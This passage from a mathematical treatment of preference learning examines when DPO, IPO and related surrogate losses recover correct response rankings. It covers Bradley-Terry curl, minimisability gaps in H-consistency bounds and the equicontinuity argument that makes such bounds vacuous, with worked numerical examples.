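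Minimizing the hinge loss can leave items tied when one should rank higher. Suppose three equally common items are positive 50%, 55% and 70% of the time. With a hinge threshold of 1, a direct calculation gives best scores of 0, 0 and 1, so the first two items tie even though the second should rank above the first.

The logistic loss succeeds because of how AUC comparisons arise. Suppose item $i$ is positive with probability $p_i$, independently of the other items. Given that exactly one of $i$ and $j$ is positive, the odds that it is $i$ are

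$$\frac{p_i(1-p_j)}{p_j(1-p_i)},$$

and the logarithm of this is $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$. That is a difference of scores, so the curl is always zero. Human comparisons of two responses come with no such guarantee, and the AUC theorem is little comfort for DPO.

### When one score does fit the comparisons

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, generalise the pattern behind AUC. Suppose that, for each prompt, one process generates winning responses and another generates losing responses, independently of each other. Then the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, with score

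$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of winners and losers. Conversely, any Bradley-Terry preferences match those of some dataset made in this way.

How a dataset's pairs were built gives a practical reason to trust or distrust the Bradley-Terry model. Pairing outputs from a "good" generator with independent outputs from a "bad" one produces Bradley-Terry preferences by construction, but if each winner is made by editing its loser, the two are no longer independent and the preferences may not follow the model. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to test in high-dimensional data such as text.

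If the preferences do follow Bradley-Terry, an unrestricted score lets DPO recover the log-odds on every compared pair, whatever the frequencies, and so rank all of them correctly. (Real policy classes can fail to contain the required score even then, which is a separate problem.)

IPO needs more than Bradley-Terry preferences to guarantee the right order. Its target score differences are proportional to $2\eta-1$. Even under Bradley-Terry, the target differences between A and B and between B and C generally don't sum to the one between A and C, so no single score can match them all. IPO still orders responses correctly under Bradley-Terry if training draws both responses independently from the same distribution, because its scores then rank responses by average win rate, and responses with higher rewards have higher average win rates.

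With other sampling schemes, IPO can rank responses in the wrong order. Let A, B, Y and X have rewards 4, 3, 1.5 and 0. Suppose 33% of comparisons are A against X, 33% are B against Y, 33% are Y against X, and 1% are A against B. A should beat B 73% of the time. But under the squared loss, the two clear wins in the chain from B to Y to X add up to a larger score gap than A's one very clear win over X, so the best IPO scores put B ahead of A by $0.12/\beta$. DPO ranks A first on the same data.

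### What a nonzero curl costs

When no single score fits the preferences exactly, DPO selects the closest one, measured by the KL divergence that makes up the DPO regret. Pukdee and colleagues show that each pair counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data.

One experiment uses two synthetic datasets built to have the same best-fitting scores, but only one dataset follows Bradley-Terry. As the number of comparisons grows from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted probabilities falls from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the Bradley-Terry data and from 10.2 to 6.6 points on the other. The learned scores approach the same target in both cases, so the extra error comes from preferences that don't fit Bradley-Terry rather than from slow learning.

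Wills and colleagues bound the cost in terms of triangle-curl. Their argument has two parts.

First, they approximate the log-odds by a difference of scores, using least squares. In the best fit, each response's score is its average log-odds against a random alternative, and the mean squared error is $\mathcal I/3$. In the A, B, C example, the error on each pair is a third of the curl, or about 1.53.

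Second, they convert this error into DPO loss using the curvature of the loss. As a function of $v=\beta u$, the curvature is $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which never exceeds $1/4$. Missing the log-odds by $e$ therefore costs at most $e^2/8$. If all probabilities, both the raters' and the model's, lie strictly between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the curvature is at least $\delta^2$ and the cost is at least $\delta^2e^2/2$. Over a class rich enough to contain the least-squares score, or to approximate it arbitrarily well, the lowest excess DPO loss therefore satisfies

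$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal I \;\le\; \text{lowest excess DPO loss}\;\le\;\frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal I,$$

where "excess" means above the minimum over all comparison functions.

Both bounds assume that the two responses are independent draws from the same distribution, that the order of presentation doesn't affect raters, and that the log-odds have a finite mean square. The last assumption excludes pairs on which raters are unanimous. Only the lower bound needs $\delta$, and it requires limits on the scores as well as on the raters. A network with unbounded scores doesn't meet this requirement, so Wills and colleagues clip the scores.

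The table gives the bounds for the example and for a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. With three equally likely responses, two independent draws give the same response a third of the time, and these pairs add no loss. We therefore multiply everything by $3/2$ to get averages over pairs of different responses.

| Preferences | Lower bound | Actual lowest excess | Upper bound |
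|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C example | 0.0001 | 0.097 | 0.293 |
| Two-thirds cycle | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.060 |

The bounds are informative for the mild cycle but very loose for the example, where the 99% pair forces $\delta$ below 0.01. The ratio between the bounds is $1/(4\delta^2)$, which is 2,500 at $\delta=0.01$.

DPO can rank responses correctly even when its excess loss is positive. If B beat C only 75% of the time, the curl would still be about 1.10, but A would have the higher total, 1.20 to 1.15, and DPO would rank all three correctly. The lower bound applies only to the surrogate loss, while the upper bound also applies to the ranking, through the square-root calibration bound.

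For actual networks there are two more sources of error. Wills and colleagues study ReLU networks with clipped scores, and prove that with probability at least $1-p$ the excess DPO loss after training on $n$ comparisons is at most

$$\underbrace{C\,(L^2N^2)^{-2\alpha/d}}_{\text{network approximation}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{24}\mathcal I}_{\text{curl}}+\underbrace{8\,\mathfrak R_n+2M\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(2/p)}{2n}}}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

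Here $L$ and $N$ set the depth and width of the network, $d$ is the dimension of its input, and $\alpha\le1$ describes how smooth the least-squares score is. $\mathfrak R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels, and $M$ depends on the clipping level. The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss on the sample. If it doesn't, the shortfall adds another term.

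A larger network shrinks the first term but can raise $\mathfrak R_n$. More data shrinks the sampling terms. Neither changes the curl. The split helps identify the kind of failure, but the approximation rate is useless as a practical estimate because, with $d=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=1$, halving the first term means multiplying the product of depth and width by $2^{250}$.

### Whether a richer representation makes things worse

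Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide the loss differently in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. A reward model usually turns each response into a vector of features, an *embedding*, and computes the score from that, so responses with the same embedding get the same score. The excess loss then splits exactly into an *embedding loss*, from merging responses that raters distinguish, and an *agreement cost*, from forcing the remaining comparisons to fit a single score. An extension of this result covers DPO.

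In the A, B, C example, suppose the embedding gives B and C the same representation. The model then correctly predicts that A beats either one 60% of the time, and the agreement cost is zero. But it also predicts that B beats C 50% of the time, which produces an embedding loss of about 0.212 per pair. An embedding that separates all three has no embedding loss but an agreement cost of 0.097.

Dong and colleagues therefore argue that a richer embedding can hurt by exposing inconsistencies that a coarser one hides. In their experiments on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the agreement cost rose with embedding dimension, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

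The exact split is correct, but the trade-off needs a qualification. If the richer embedding retains all the information in the coarser one, and the score can depend on the embedding in any way, then every score that was available before is still available, so the total loss under exact minimisation cannot rise. Any rise must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting, too little data or restrictions on the score.

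Their lower bound on the agreement cost is $1/18$ of the average squared curl of the preferences as seen through the embedding, with lopsided pairs given less weight. It has a similar limitation, since it applies only to rewards whose predictions are never more lopsided than those preferences. They call this condition mild, but the best DPO scores in the A, B, C example violate it, predicting 77% for A over C where raters split 60 to 40.

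### Is the win-rate order wrong?

Voting theorists call the total-win-rate rule the *Borda count*. A response's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with observing that a fitted Bradley-Terry model orders responses by this score. In the example, the scores are 60% for A, 69.5% for B and 20.5% for C.

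Putting B first is a mistake under the ranking error, but someone who cares about raters' average satisfaction might want B. Suppose 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, which gives nearly the percentages in the example. These comparisons don't determine which response is better on average. B is better if the first group likes it almost as much as A and the second group detests A, but A is better if the first group loves A and nobody cares much about the rest.

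Gölz and colleagues work out how much this ambiguity can reduce average utility. In their model, each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(b\times\text{utility difference})$. We write $b$ for their $\beta$ to distinguish it from DPO's $\beta$. The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

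With one comparison per rater and many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D=\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

RLHF and DPO are equivalent in this model. Their distortion is at most $D^2$ when there is no penalty for leaving the reference policy, and at least about $b$ when $b$ is large. At $b=5$, $D$ is about 2.5 and $D^2$ is about 6.4.

The distortion of RLHF can be much worse when the trained policy must stay close to the reference policy, growing exponentially in $b$. The construction resembles the A, B, C example. Nearly all comparisons of A or B are against a popular third response, so the fitted scores are less accurate for A against B. The reference policy almost never produces the third response, so the trained policy is left to choose between A and B using those inaccurate scores. In this worst case, the comparison pairs come from a very different distribution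 than the reference policy's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem because it doesn't fit a score. It searches for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. Its distortion is exactly $D$ with or without the constraint.

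Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, also use no preference model. They prove that their method converges to the distribution of responses that people label as good as data accumulate. But the method needs the reference policy to produce good responses at the same rate for every prompt, which is unlikely when some prompts are much harder than others.

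## Consistency within a restricted class, and the minimisability gap

Fine-tuning a language model searches a hypothesis set $H$ much smaller than the set of all score functions. If even the best member of $H$ has positive surrogate regret against all functions, no sequence of models from $H$ can drive its surrogate regret to zero, so Bayes consistency has no consequences for $H$.

Bayes consistency can also be a poor guide to choosing a loss. In *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, Long and Servedio (2013) generated ten-class data that a linear classifier can label perfectly, and trained linear classifiers on it with two losses. One was a Bayes-consistent logistic loss that treats each class's score separately. The other, due to Crammer and Singer, is not Bayes consistent and is zero once the correct class leads every other class by at least 1. Over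 five runs, average test accuracy was 87.5% with the consistent loss and 94.4% with the inconsistent one. Long and Servedio attribute the difference to the fact that a good linear classifier for these data has to give high scores to several classes at once. The logistic loss penalises high scores for wrong classes however far ahead the correct class is, while the Crammer-Singer loss stops penalising them once the correct class is far enough ahead.

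### H-consistency bounds

Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced *H-consistency bounds* in 2022, and *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong's 2025 thesis, develops them at length. Write $R^*(H)$ and $R_\Phi^*(H)$ for the lowest ranking error and the lowest surrogate loss in $H$. The bound is

$$R(h)-R^*(H)+M(H)\;\le\;\Gamma\big(R_\Phi(h)-R_\Phi^*(H)+M_\Phi(H)\big),$$

and it must hold for every $h$ in $H$ and every distribution of prompts, pairs and labels. Its terms are:

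- $R(h)-R^*(H)$, the ranking regret within $H$.
- $R_\Phi(h)-R_\Phi^*(H)$, the surrogate regret within $H$, which is the part that better training can remove.
- $\Gamma$, a non-decreasing concave function with $\Gamma(0)=0$, which converts surrogate loss into ranking error.
- $M(H)$ and $M_\Phi(H)$, the *minimisability gaps* of the ranking error and the surrogate.

If $C_\Phi(h)$ is the expected surrogate loss of $h$ on a single pair, the surrogate gap is

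$$M_\Phi(H)=\inf_{h\in H}\mathbb{E}\big[C_\Phi(h)\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{h\in H}C_\Phi(h)\Big].$$

The first term uses one member of $H$ for every pair, while the second allows a different member for each pair. Choosing separately for each pair cannot increase the expected loss, so the gap is never negative.

The gaps enter because the proofs work one pair at a time. They bound the ranking regret on each pair by $\Gamma$ of the surrogate regret, then use Jensen's inequality to extend the bound to the average over pairs. The average of the per-pair regrets equals the regret within $H$ plus the gap. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) derive the general form of the bound this way in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*.

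We can't drop the minimisability gaps from the bound. In the previous section's example of A, B and C, the DPO minimiser over all score functions has zero surrogate regret within that class but a ranking regret of 0.067, so a bound without gaps would need $\Gamma(0)\ge 0.067$. The ranking gap here is zero, because the order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair, and the DPO gap is 0.097, the excess loss that no score function can remove. With these gaps included, the square-root bound allows a ranking regret of up to $\sqrt{2\times0.097}\approx0.44$, which is consistent with 0.067.

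Once training has brought the surrogate regret to zero, what remains is

$$R(h)-R^*(H)\;\le\;\Gamma\big(M_\Phi(H)\big)-M(H).$$

A bound is therefore useful if $\Gamma$ is small near zero and the surrogate gap is also small. It is vacuous if $\Gamma$ is at least 1 everywhere, because no ranking error exceeds 1. It is also vacuous for a particular dataset if the gap alone is large enough to make $\Gamma$ at least 1. The gap depends on the unknown preference probabilities, and *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* describes it as something we cannot hope to estimate or minimise.

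### Two prompts with opposite preferences

Take two equally likely prompts, each with one pair of responses $y$ and $y'$. Raters always prefer $y$ on the first prompt and $y'$ on the second. The model has a single parameter $\theta \in [-2,2]$, which is the score difference $u(y,y')$ on both prompts, so the score range is $K=2$. Set $\beta=1$.

Whatever $\theta$ is, the model ranks one prompt's pair correctly and the other's wrongly, so its ranking error is 0.5. If we could choose $\theta$ afresh for each prompt, the error would be zero. The expected DPO loss is

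$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-\theta})+\tfrac12\log(1+e^{\theta}),$$

which is lowest at $\theta=0$, where it equals $\log 2$. With a fresh choice for each prompt, we would take $\theta=2$ and then $\theta=-2$, for a loss of $\log(1+e^{-2})$.

| | Best single $\theta$ | Best $\theta$ for each prompt | Minimisability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking error | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.566 |

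DPO training ends at $\theta=0$ with a ranking error of 0.5, the lowest possible in this class. On the left-hand side of the bound, $R^*(H)$ and $M(H)$ cancel, leaving $R(h)\le\Gamma(0.566)$.

No valid $\Gamma$ makes that informative. Suppose the data contain only the second prompt. With a single pair, both gaps are zero. The rule $\mathrm{sign}(0)=1$ counts the model with $\theta=0$ as ranking $y$ first, so its ranking error is 1. Its surrogate regret is $0.693-0.127=0.566$. The bound must hold here too, so $\Gamma(0.566)\ge1$. With both prompts, every valid bound therefore allows an error of 1, although the true error is 0.5.

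The right-hand side depends only on the sum of regret and gap, so it can be the same for a badly trained model that gets everything wrong and a perfectly trained one that can't minimise the loss on every input at once.

An older approach to restricted classes takes a bound over all functions and adds the *approximation error*, which is the surrogate regret of the best member of $H$ against all functions. Here it is 0.693, since an unrestricted function can bring the DPO loss to zero. Mao and colleagues prove that the minimisability gap never exceeds the approximation error, so H-consistency bounds can be tighter. In this case the gap is smaller by 0.127, which doesn't help.

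A richer class does not always have a smaller gap. Raising the score range from 2 to 10 increases the DPO gap from 0.566 to 0.693, because the lowest achievable loss on each prompt separately falls while the lowest achievable loss on both together does not change. Adding a second parameter so that the model can treat the two prompts separately removes both gaps at any score range.

### When the gap vanishes

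The gap is zero if $H$ contains all comparison functions, since a single function can then take the best value on every pair. Mohri and Zhong state that the gaps also vanish in preference learning when $H$ is the set of all measurable functions. But their functions score individual responses, and the statement is false in general for such functions, as the DPO gap in the example of A, B and C shows. The two-thirds cycle from the previous section also has a ranking gap, because any order has an error of at least 4/9, while ranking each pair separately would give 1/3.

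For DPO, both gaps are zero if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r$ and $H$ contains the true reward, in the sense that it contains $h^*=r/\beta$ up to a constant for each prompt. The proof is short. On every pair, $h^*$ has $\beta u=r(x,y)-r(x,y')$, which is the preference log-odds. That is the value that minimises the expected DPO loss on the pair among all functions. Hence

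$$R_\Phi^*(H)\;\le\;R_\Phi(h^*)\;=\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{u\in\mathbb{R}}C_\eta(u)\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{h\in H}C_\Phi(h)\Big]\;\le\;R_\Phi^*(H).$$

The two ends of the chain are equal, so all its terms are equal and $M_\Phi(H)=0$. Since $h^*$ also agrees with the majority preference on every pair, replacing the DPO loss with the ranking error in the same chain gives $M(H)=0$.

For a policy class, containing $h^*$ means containing the optimal policy $\pi_r$ from the DPO derivation, which is a strong assumption about a real network. That assumption is also not enough for IPO, because even under Bradley-Terry its pairwise targets can't all be differences of a single score function. With rewards 2, 1 and 0, equally frequent pairs and $\beta=1$, the IPO gap over all score functions is about 0.0007, which is small but doesn't shrink with more data.

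### H-calibration and asymptotic H-consistency

Three other guarantees for restricted classes have similar names. *Asymptotic H-consistency* is Bayes consistency with both regrets measured within $H$. It gives no rate and has no gap terms.

*H-calibration* concerns one pair at a time. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) uses a uniform version due to Steinwart. It requires that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$, the same for all pairs and all values of $\eta$, such that if a member of $H$ has expected surrogate loss on a pair within $\delta$ of the best in $H$, then its ranking error on that pair is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $H$.

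Calibration implies consistency when the minimisability gaps are zero, but not in general. DPO over all score functions is H-calibrated, because a score function can take any value on any single pair, and misranking a pair with majority lead $t=|2\eta-1|$ raises the loss by at least $t^2/2$. However, it is not asymptotically H-consistent, as A, B and C show.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama mistakenly concluded in 2020 that their calibrated losses were also consistent for adversarial classification, where a classifier must give the right label to an input and to everything within a small distance of it. Awasthi and colleagues later proved that no continuous surrogate is consistent in that setting without assumptions about the distribution, even though some are calibrated.

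The meaning of "H-consistent" also varies between papers. Mohri and Zhong call a surrogate H-consistent if it has a bound that includes the minimisability gap terms. DPO over all score functions is H-consistent in that sense but inconsistent in the asymptotic sense, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses.

### When the class contains a perfect ranker

*Realisable H-consistency*, which Long and Servedio introduced to explain their experiment, is a much weaker condition. The surrogate has to succeed only on distributions for which some member of $H$ makes no errors. For preferences, this is possible only if raters are unanimous on every pair.

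They prove that the Crammer-Singer loss has this property for any class *closed under scaling*, meaning that if $h$ is in $H$ then so is every multiple of $h$. Their proof also covers the logistic loss applied to the correct class's score minus the highest other score, which is the DPO loss when there are two responses.

If $h$ ranks every pair correctly, multiplying it by a large number makes every score difference large and brings the expected DPO loss as close to zero as we like. Each misranked pair has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so a model with an expected DPO loss of $\varepsilon$ has a ranking error of at most $\varepsilon/\log2\approx1.44\,\varepsilon$.

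IPO lacks this property because its loss rises once a score difference exceeds $1/(2\beta)$. Suppose raters always prefer A to B, A to X, B to Y, and Y to X. Comparisons of A with B make up 1% of the data, and the other three pairs split the rest equally. The order A, B, Y, X agrees with every preference. But IPO pulls the score difference in each compared pair towards $1/(2\beta)$, so the data pull B towards $1/\beta$ above X, through Y, and A towards only $1/(2\beta)$ above X. The best IPO scores put B ahead of A by $0.42/\beta$. The mistake persists until comparisons of A with B reach 10% of the data.

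DPO's consistency requires a model class in which scores can be scaled freely. With $\beta=1$ and scores limited to a range of 2, its minimiser on the same data gives A and B the same score, at the top of the range.

The loss that did badly in Long and Servedio's experiment fails the test for linear classifiers. On an eight-class construction that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, its minimiser mislabels a fifth of the data. Zhang and Agarwal (2020), in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, trace failures of this kind to the choice of scoring functions. They recover the right linear model by minimising the same loss over a larger, carefully chosen class, which shows that consistency depends on the combination of loss and class.

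### A restricted class with a working bound

H-consistency bounds with a useful $\Gamma$ do exist for restricted classes in ordinary binary classification. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* proves one for the logistic loss and linear classifiers $w\cdot x+b$, with limits on the size of $w$ and with $|b|\le B$. In natural logarithms, and with $t$ for the left-hand side of the bound (classification regret within $H$ plus its gap), the surrogate regret plus its gap is at least

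$$\mathcal{T}_B(t)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\big[(1+t)\log(1+t)+(1-t)\log(1-t)\big], & t\le\tanh(B/2),\\[2pt] \tfrac{B}{2}\,t-\log\cosh(B/2), & t>\tanh(B/2).\end{cases}$$

The function $\Gamma$ is the inverse of $\mathcal{T}_B$. If the majority label leads by $t$ on an input, a classifier that gets that input wrong has an expected loss of at least $\log 2$ on it. Some member of $H$ can do better, because changing $b$ alone allows any score from $-B$ to $B$. $\mathcal{T}_B(t)$ is the improvement that this range guarantees.

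With $B=2$, the first case applies up to $t=0.76$, and in that range limiting the scores does not weaken the guarantee compared with an unrestricted function. The guarantee is harder to obtain when $B$ is smaller. To ensure $t\le0.1$, the surrogate regret plus gap must fall to 0.0050 when $B=2$, to 0.0038 when $B=0.1$ and to 0.0005 when $B=0.01$. The thesis also proves that the bound is tight and extends it to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where $B$ is multiplied by a limit on the output weights.

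All of this relies on the bias $b$, which gives every input a score range of at least $B$. In ranking, the bias cancels from $h(x,y)-h(x,y')$, so the score range on a pair depends on how far apart the model can score the two responses. For near-identical responses, that range can be arbitrarily close to zero. This is why Mohri and Zhong find that every such bound for ranking is vacuous when the class is equicontinuous.

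## Equicontinuity, and why the bounds become empty

Mohri and Zhong's theorem concerns classes in which some pairs of responses have arbitrarily small score ranges. It is correct but narrower than their summaries suggest.

### Two definitions of equicontinuity

A function is continuous at a point if inputs close to that point get values close to its value there. A class of functions is *equicontinuous* at the point if the same meaning of "close" works for every function in the class. Formally, $H$ is equicontinuous at $z_0$ if for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that

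$$|h(z)-h(z_0)|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } h\in H \text{ and every } z \text{ within distance } \delta \text{ of } z_0.$$

Each function $h(z)=wz$ on the real line is continuous. If $|w|\le 10$, then $\delta=\varepsilon/10$ works for all of them, so the class is equicontinuous. If $w$ can be any real number, no single $\delta$ works for all of them, so the class is not equicontinuous.

Mohri and Zhong use a different condition under the same name. They call $H$ equicontinuous if for every $\varepsilon>0$ there are a prompt $x$ and two different responses $y$ and $y'$ such that

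$$\sup_{h\in H}|h(x,y)-h(x,y')|<\varepsilon.$$

The condition requires only one such pair for each $\varepsilon$, and the class can behave arbitrarily on all other pairs. It is deliberately weak, because a negative result is stronger when it assumes less.

Mohri and Zhong's condition is weaker than the standard definition only if some response has other responses arbitrarily close to it. If there is a minimum distance between responses, every class is equicontinuous in the standard sense, because we can choose $\delta$ below that distance, and then no two different responses are within $\delta$ of each other. Their condition can still fail in that case. From here on, we use "equicontinuous" in their sense.

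### The theorem

A class is *regular* if, for every pair of different responses, it contains a member that ranks the first one higher and a member that ranks the second one higher. Mohri and Zhong's Theorem 4.3 assumes that:

- $H$ is regular and equicontinuous, and it contains the zero function $h_0$, which gives every response a score of 0;
- the surrogate $\Phi$ is continuous and non-increasing (the theorem statement omits this, but the proof uses it);
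- $\Gamma$ is non-decreasing and continuous at 0, and the H-consistency bound holds with this $\Gamma$ for every $h\in H$ and every distribution.

The conclusion is that $\Gamma(t)\ge1$ for every $t\ge0$, which makes the bound vacuous.

The result adapts an older one about ranking in general. *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) showed that no meaningful bounds exist for most classes used in practice, including linear models and neural networks. *Ranking with Abstention* (2023), by the same three researchers, gives a proof. The theorem there uses the standard definition of equicontinuity at one point $z_0$ and requires $z_0$ to be an interior point of the input space, which guarantees that other inputs lie arbitrarily close to it. The 2026 theorem adds prompts and directly assumes that arbitrarily close pairs exist, but the proof is almost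 the same.

### The proof, step by step

1. **Choose a hard pair.** Fix $\varepsilon>0$. By equicontinuity, there are a prompt $x$ and responses $y\ne y'$ whose scores differ by less than $\varepsilon$ under every member of $H$.

2. **Put all the data on it.** Let the distribution contain only this pair, and let raters always prefer $y'$, so $w=-1$. With a single pair, choosing one member of $H$ for all the data is the same as choosing one for each pair, so both minimisability gaps are zero.

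3. **Find the lowest ranking error in $H$.** By regularity, some member ranks $y'$ first, so the lowest error is 0.

4. **Find the ranking error of the zero function.** Its score difference is 0. Under the convention $\mathrm{sign}(0)=1$, it ranks $y$ first, so its error is 1.

5. **Bound its surrogate regret.** The zero function has a surrogate loss of $\Phi(0)$. Any other member has a loss of $\Phi(u)$ for some $u$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and since $\Phi$ is non-increasing, this is at least $\Phi(\varepsilon)$. The surrogate regret of the zero function is therefore at most $\Phi(0)-\Phi(\varepsilon)$.

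6. **Insert both into the bound.** This gives
$$1\;\le\;\Gamma\big(\Phi(0)-\Phi(\varepsilon)\big).$$

7. **Let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero.** Since $\Phi$ is continuous, $\Phi(0)-\Phi(\varepsilon)$ tends to 0. Since $\Gamma$ is continuous at 0, it follows that $\Gamma(0)\ge1$. Since $\Gamma$ is non-decreasing, it is at least 1 everywhere.

The continuity of $\Gamma$ matters very little. Without it, step 6 still gives $\Gamma(t)\ge1$ for every positive $t$, so a bound could be informative only when the surrogate regret is exactly zero.

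The raters are unanimous, so label noise doesn't cause this, and the low-noise assumptions that improve the square-root rate for unrestricted functions don't help.

### The same argument in numbers

Suppose $\beta=1$ and the scores of $y$ and $y'$ differ by at most 0.01 for every member of $H$. The zero function has a DPO loss of $\log 2\approx0.6931$. The best member scores $y'$ above $y$ by 0.01 and has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-0.01})\approx0.6882$. The zero function therefore has a surrogate regret of about 0.005 and a ranking error of 1, so any valid $\Gamma$ must satisfy $\Gamma(0.005)\ge1$.

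If the cap is 0.0001 instead, the regret falls to 0.00005, but the ranking error is still 1. In the previous section's example, where scores had a range of 2, the same reasoning showed only that $\Gamma(0.566)\ge1$. A bound for that class can still be useful at small regrets, but equicontinuity rules this out.

Exact minimisation would succeed here, since the model with the lowest loss ranks the pair correctly. But another model can come within 0.005 of that loss and still rank the pair incorrectly.

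### Near-ties in place of ties

The zero function has a ranking error of 1 only because a tie counts as a vote for the first response. If a tie counted as half an error, the zero function's error would be 1/2, and the proof would give only $\Gamma\ge1/2$. Mao and colleagues count ties this way in a second theorem, for items that belong to two classes, and reach the same weaker conclusion.

A small change to the proof removes the dependence on ties. Regularity also provides a member of $H$ that ranks $y$ strictly above $y'$. Equicontinuity keeps that lead below $\varepsilon$, so the member's surrogate loss is at most $\Phi(-\varepsilon)$. Its ranking error is 1 under any tie rule, and its regret is at most

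$$\Phi(-\varepsilon)-\Phi(\varepsilon),$$

which also tends to zero. For DPO this difference is exactly $\beta\varepsilon$. In the numerical example, a model that prefers the wrong response by 0.0001 has a surrogate regret of 0.00504, compared with 0.00499 for the tie.

So the theorem holds without the tie convention or the assumption that $H$ contains the zero function. That assumption is harmless for DPO anyway, because the zero function corresponds to the reference policy, where training usually starts.

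### IPO and other losses

The proof assumes a non-increasing loss, and the IPO loss increases once $u$ passes $1/(2\beta)$. Taken literally, the proof does not cover IPO. But monotonicity serves only to bound the loss on a very short interval around zero, and continuity at zero does the same job. For any $\Phi$ that is continuous at zero,

$$\text{regret of the zero function}\;\le\;\Phi(0)-\inf_{|u|<\varepsilon}\Phi(u)\;\to\;0 .$$

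The rest of the proof is unchanged. With $\beta=1$ and the cap at 0.01, the IPO loss is 0.25 for the zero function and $0.49^2=0.2401$ for the best member. The zero function therefore has an IPO regret of 0.0099 and a ranking error of 1.

The hinge loss in SLiC-HF and the linear-core losses are also continuous at zero, so the same argument applies. The linear rate of linear-core losses requires a model class that can produce score differences of at least 1. Subtracting a margin from the score difference also leaves the loss continuous, so guarantees for margin-shifted losses include an extra term. Only a loss with a jump at zero, like the ranking error, could fall outside the theorem, and gradient descent can't minimise such a loss directly.

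### Which models are equicontinuous

Mao and colleagues check the condition for two common classes, with inputs in the unit ball.

- **Linear models** $h(z)=w\cdot z+b$ with $\|w\|\le W$. The bias cancels in the difference, so two inputs at distance $d$ get scores at most $Wd$ apart.
- **ReLU networks with one hidden layer**, with weights of norm at most $W$ into each hidden unit and output weights whose absolute values sum to at most $\Lambda$. Here the limit is $\Lambda W d$.

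More generally, the condition holds for networks of any depth that share a Lipschitz constant, a common limit on how fast the output can change with the input. For example, if two embeddings are 0.001 apart, a linear reward model with $W=10$ gives them rewards that differ by at most 0.01, the cap in the numerical example.

These classes qualify because they limit the weights and allow inputs that are arbitrarily close together. Removing either condition removes the problem, at least formally.

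Suppose first that a regular class is closed under rescaling, so that it contains every positive multiple of each member $h$. For any pair, some member gives a non-zero score difference, and its multiples give arbitrarily large differences. No pair has a small range, so the class is not equicontinuous.

Suppose there are only finitely many pairs. Regularity gives each pair a positive range, so the smallest range is also positive, and the definition fails for any $\varepsilon$ below it. A regular class on finitely many pairs is therefore never equicontinuous, with or without limits on the weights.

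Language models produce sequences from a finite vocabulary, usually with a maximum length, so they technically fall under the finite case. That alone does not help much, because 100,000 tokens and a length of 1,000 give about $10^{5000}$ possible responses, and the smallest score range among all pairs of responses could be tiny.

A class of continuous functions need not be equicontinuous, because continuity is a property of each function separately. The example $h(z)=wz$ with unlimited $w$ shows this. Mohri and Zhong argue that modern language models naturally satisfy equicontinuity because they represent continuous mappings in a high-dimensional space, but continuity alone doesn't establish it. Later in the same paper, they attribute the success of margin-based methods to language models' unbounded logits, which let training scale the scores to meet any margin. A regular class with that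 property cannot be equicontinuous, so the two descriptions can't both be true of the same $H$, though both may be reasonable for different purposes.

How widely the scores can range depends on what we count as the hypothesis set $H$. If $H$ is everything the architecture can express with any weights, the scores can usually grow without limit. If $H$ is what training can reach within a fixed number of steps, with weight decay and a small learning rate, the weights are limited in practice, and very similar responses may have a small score range.

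In one experiment, Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 synthetic pairs of responses with the same meaning and nearly the same text. Standard DPO ended with a loss of about 0.17 and an implicit margin of about 1.70. The two figures agree if the margin is $\beta u$, since $\log(1+e^{-1.7})\approx0.17$. The model separated near-identical responses by far more than the tiny differences in the proof. Both figures were measured on the 100 training pairs, and harder pairs may exist, but similar text alone evidently doesn't force the scores to be close.

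### A bound that depends on the smallest achievable difference

For a real model, then, the size of the smallest score range matters more than whether it is exactly zero, so the following calculation replaces the yes-or-no condition with a number. Suppose that on every pair, the score differences available in $H$ include every value from $-c$ to $c$. Equicontinuity is the case where no positive $c$ satisfies this condition.

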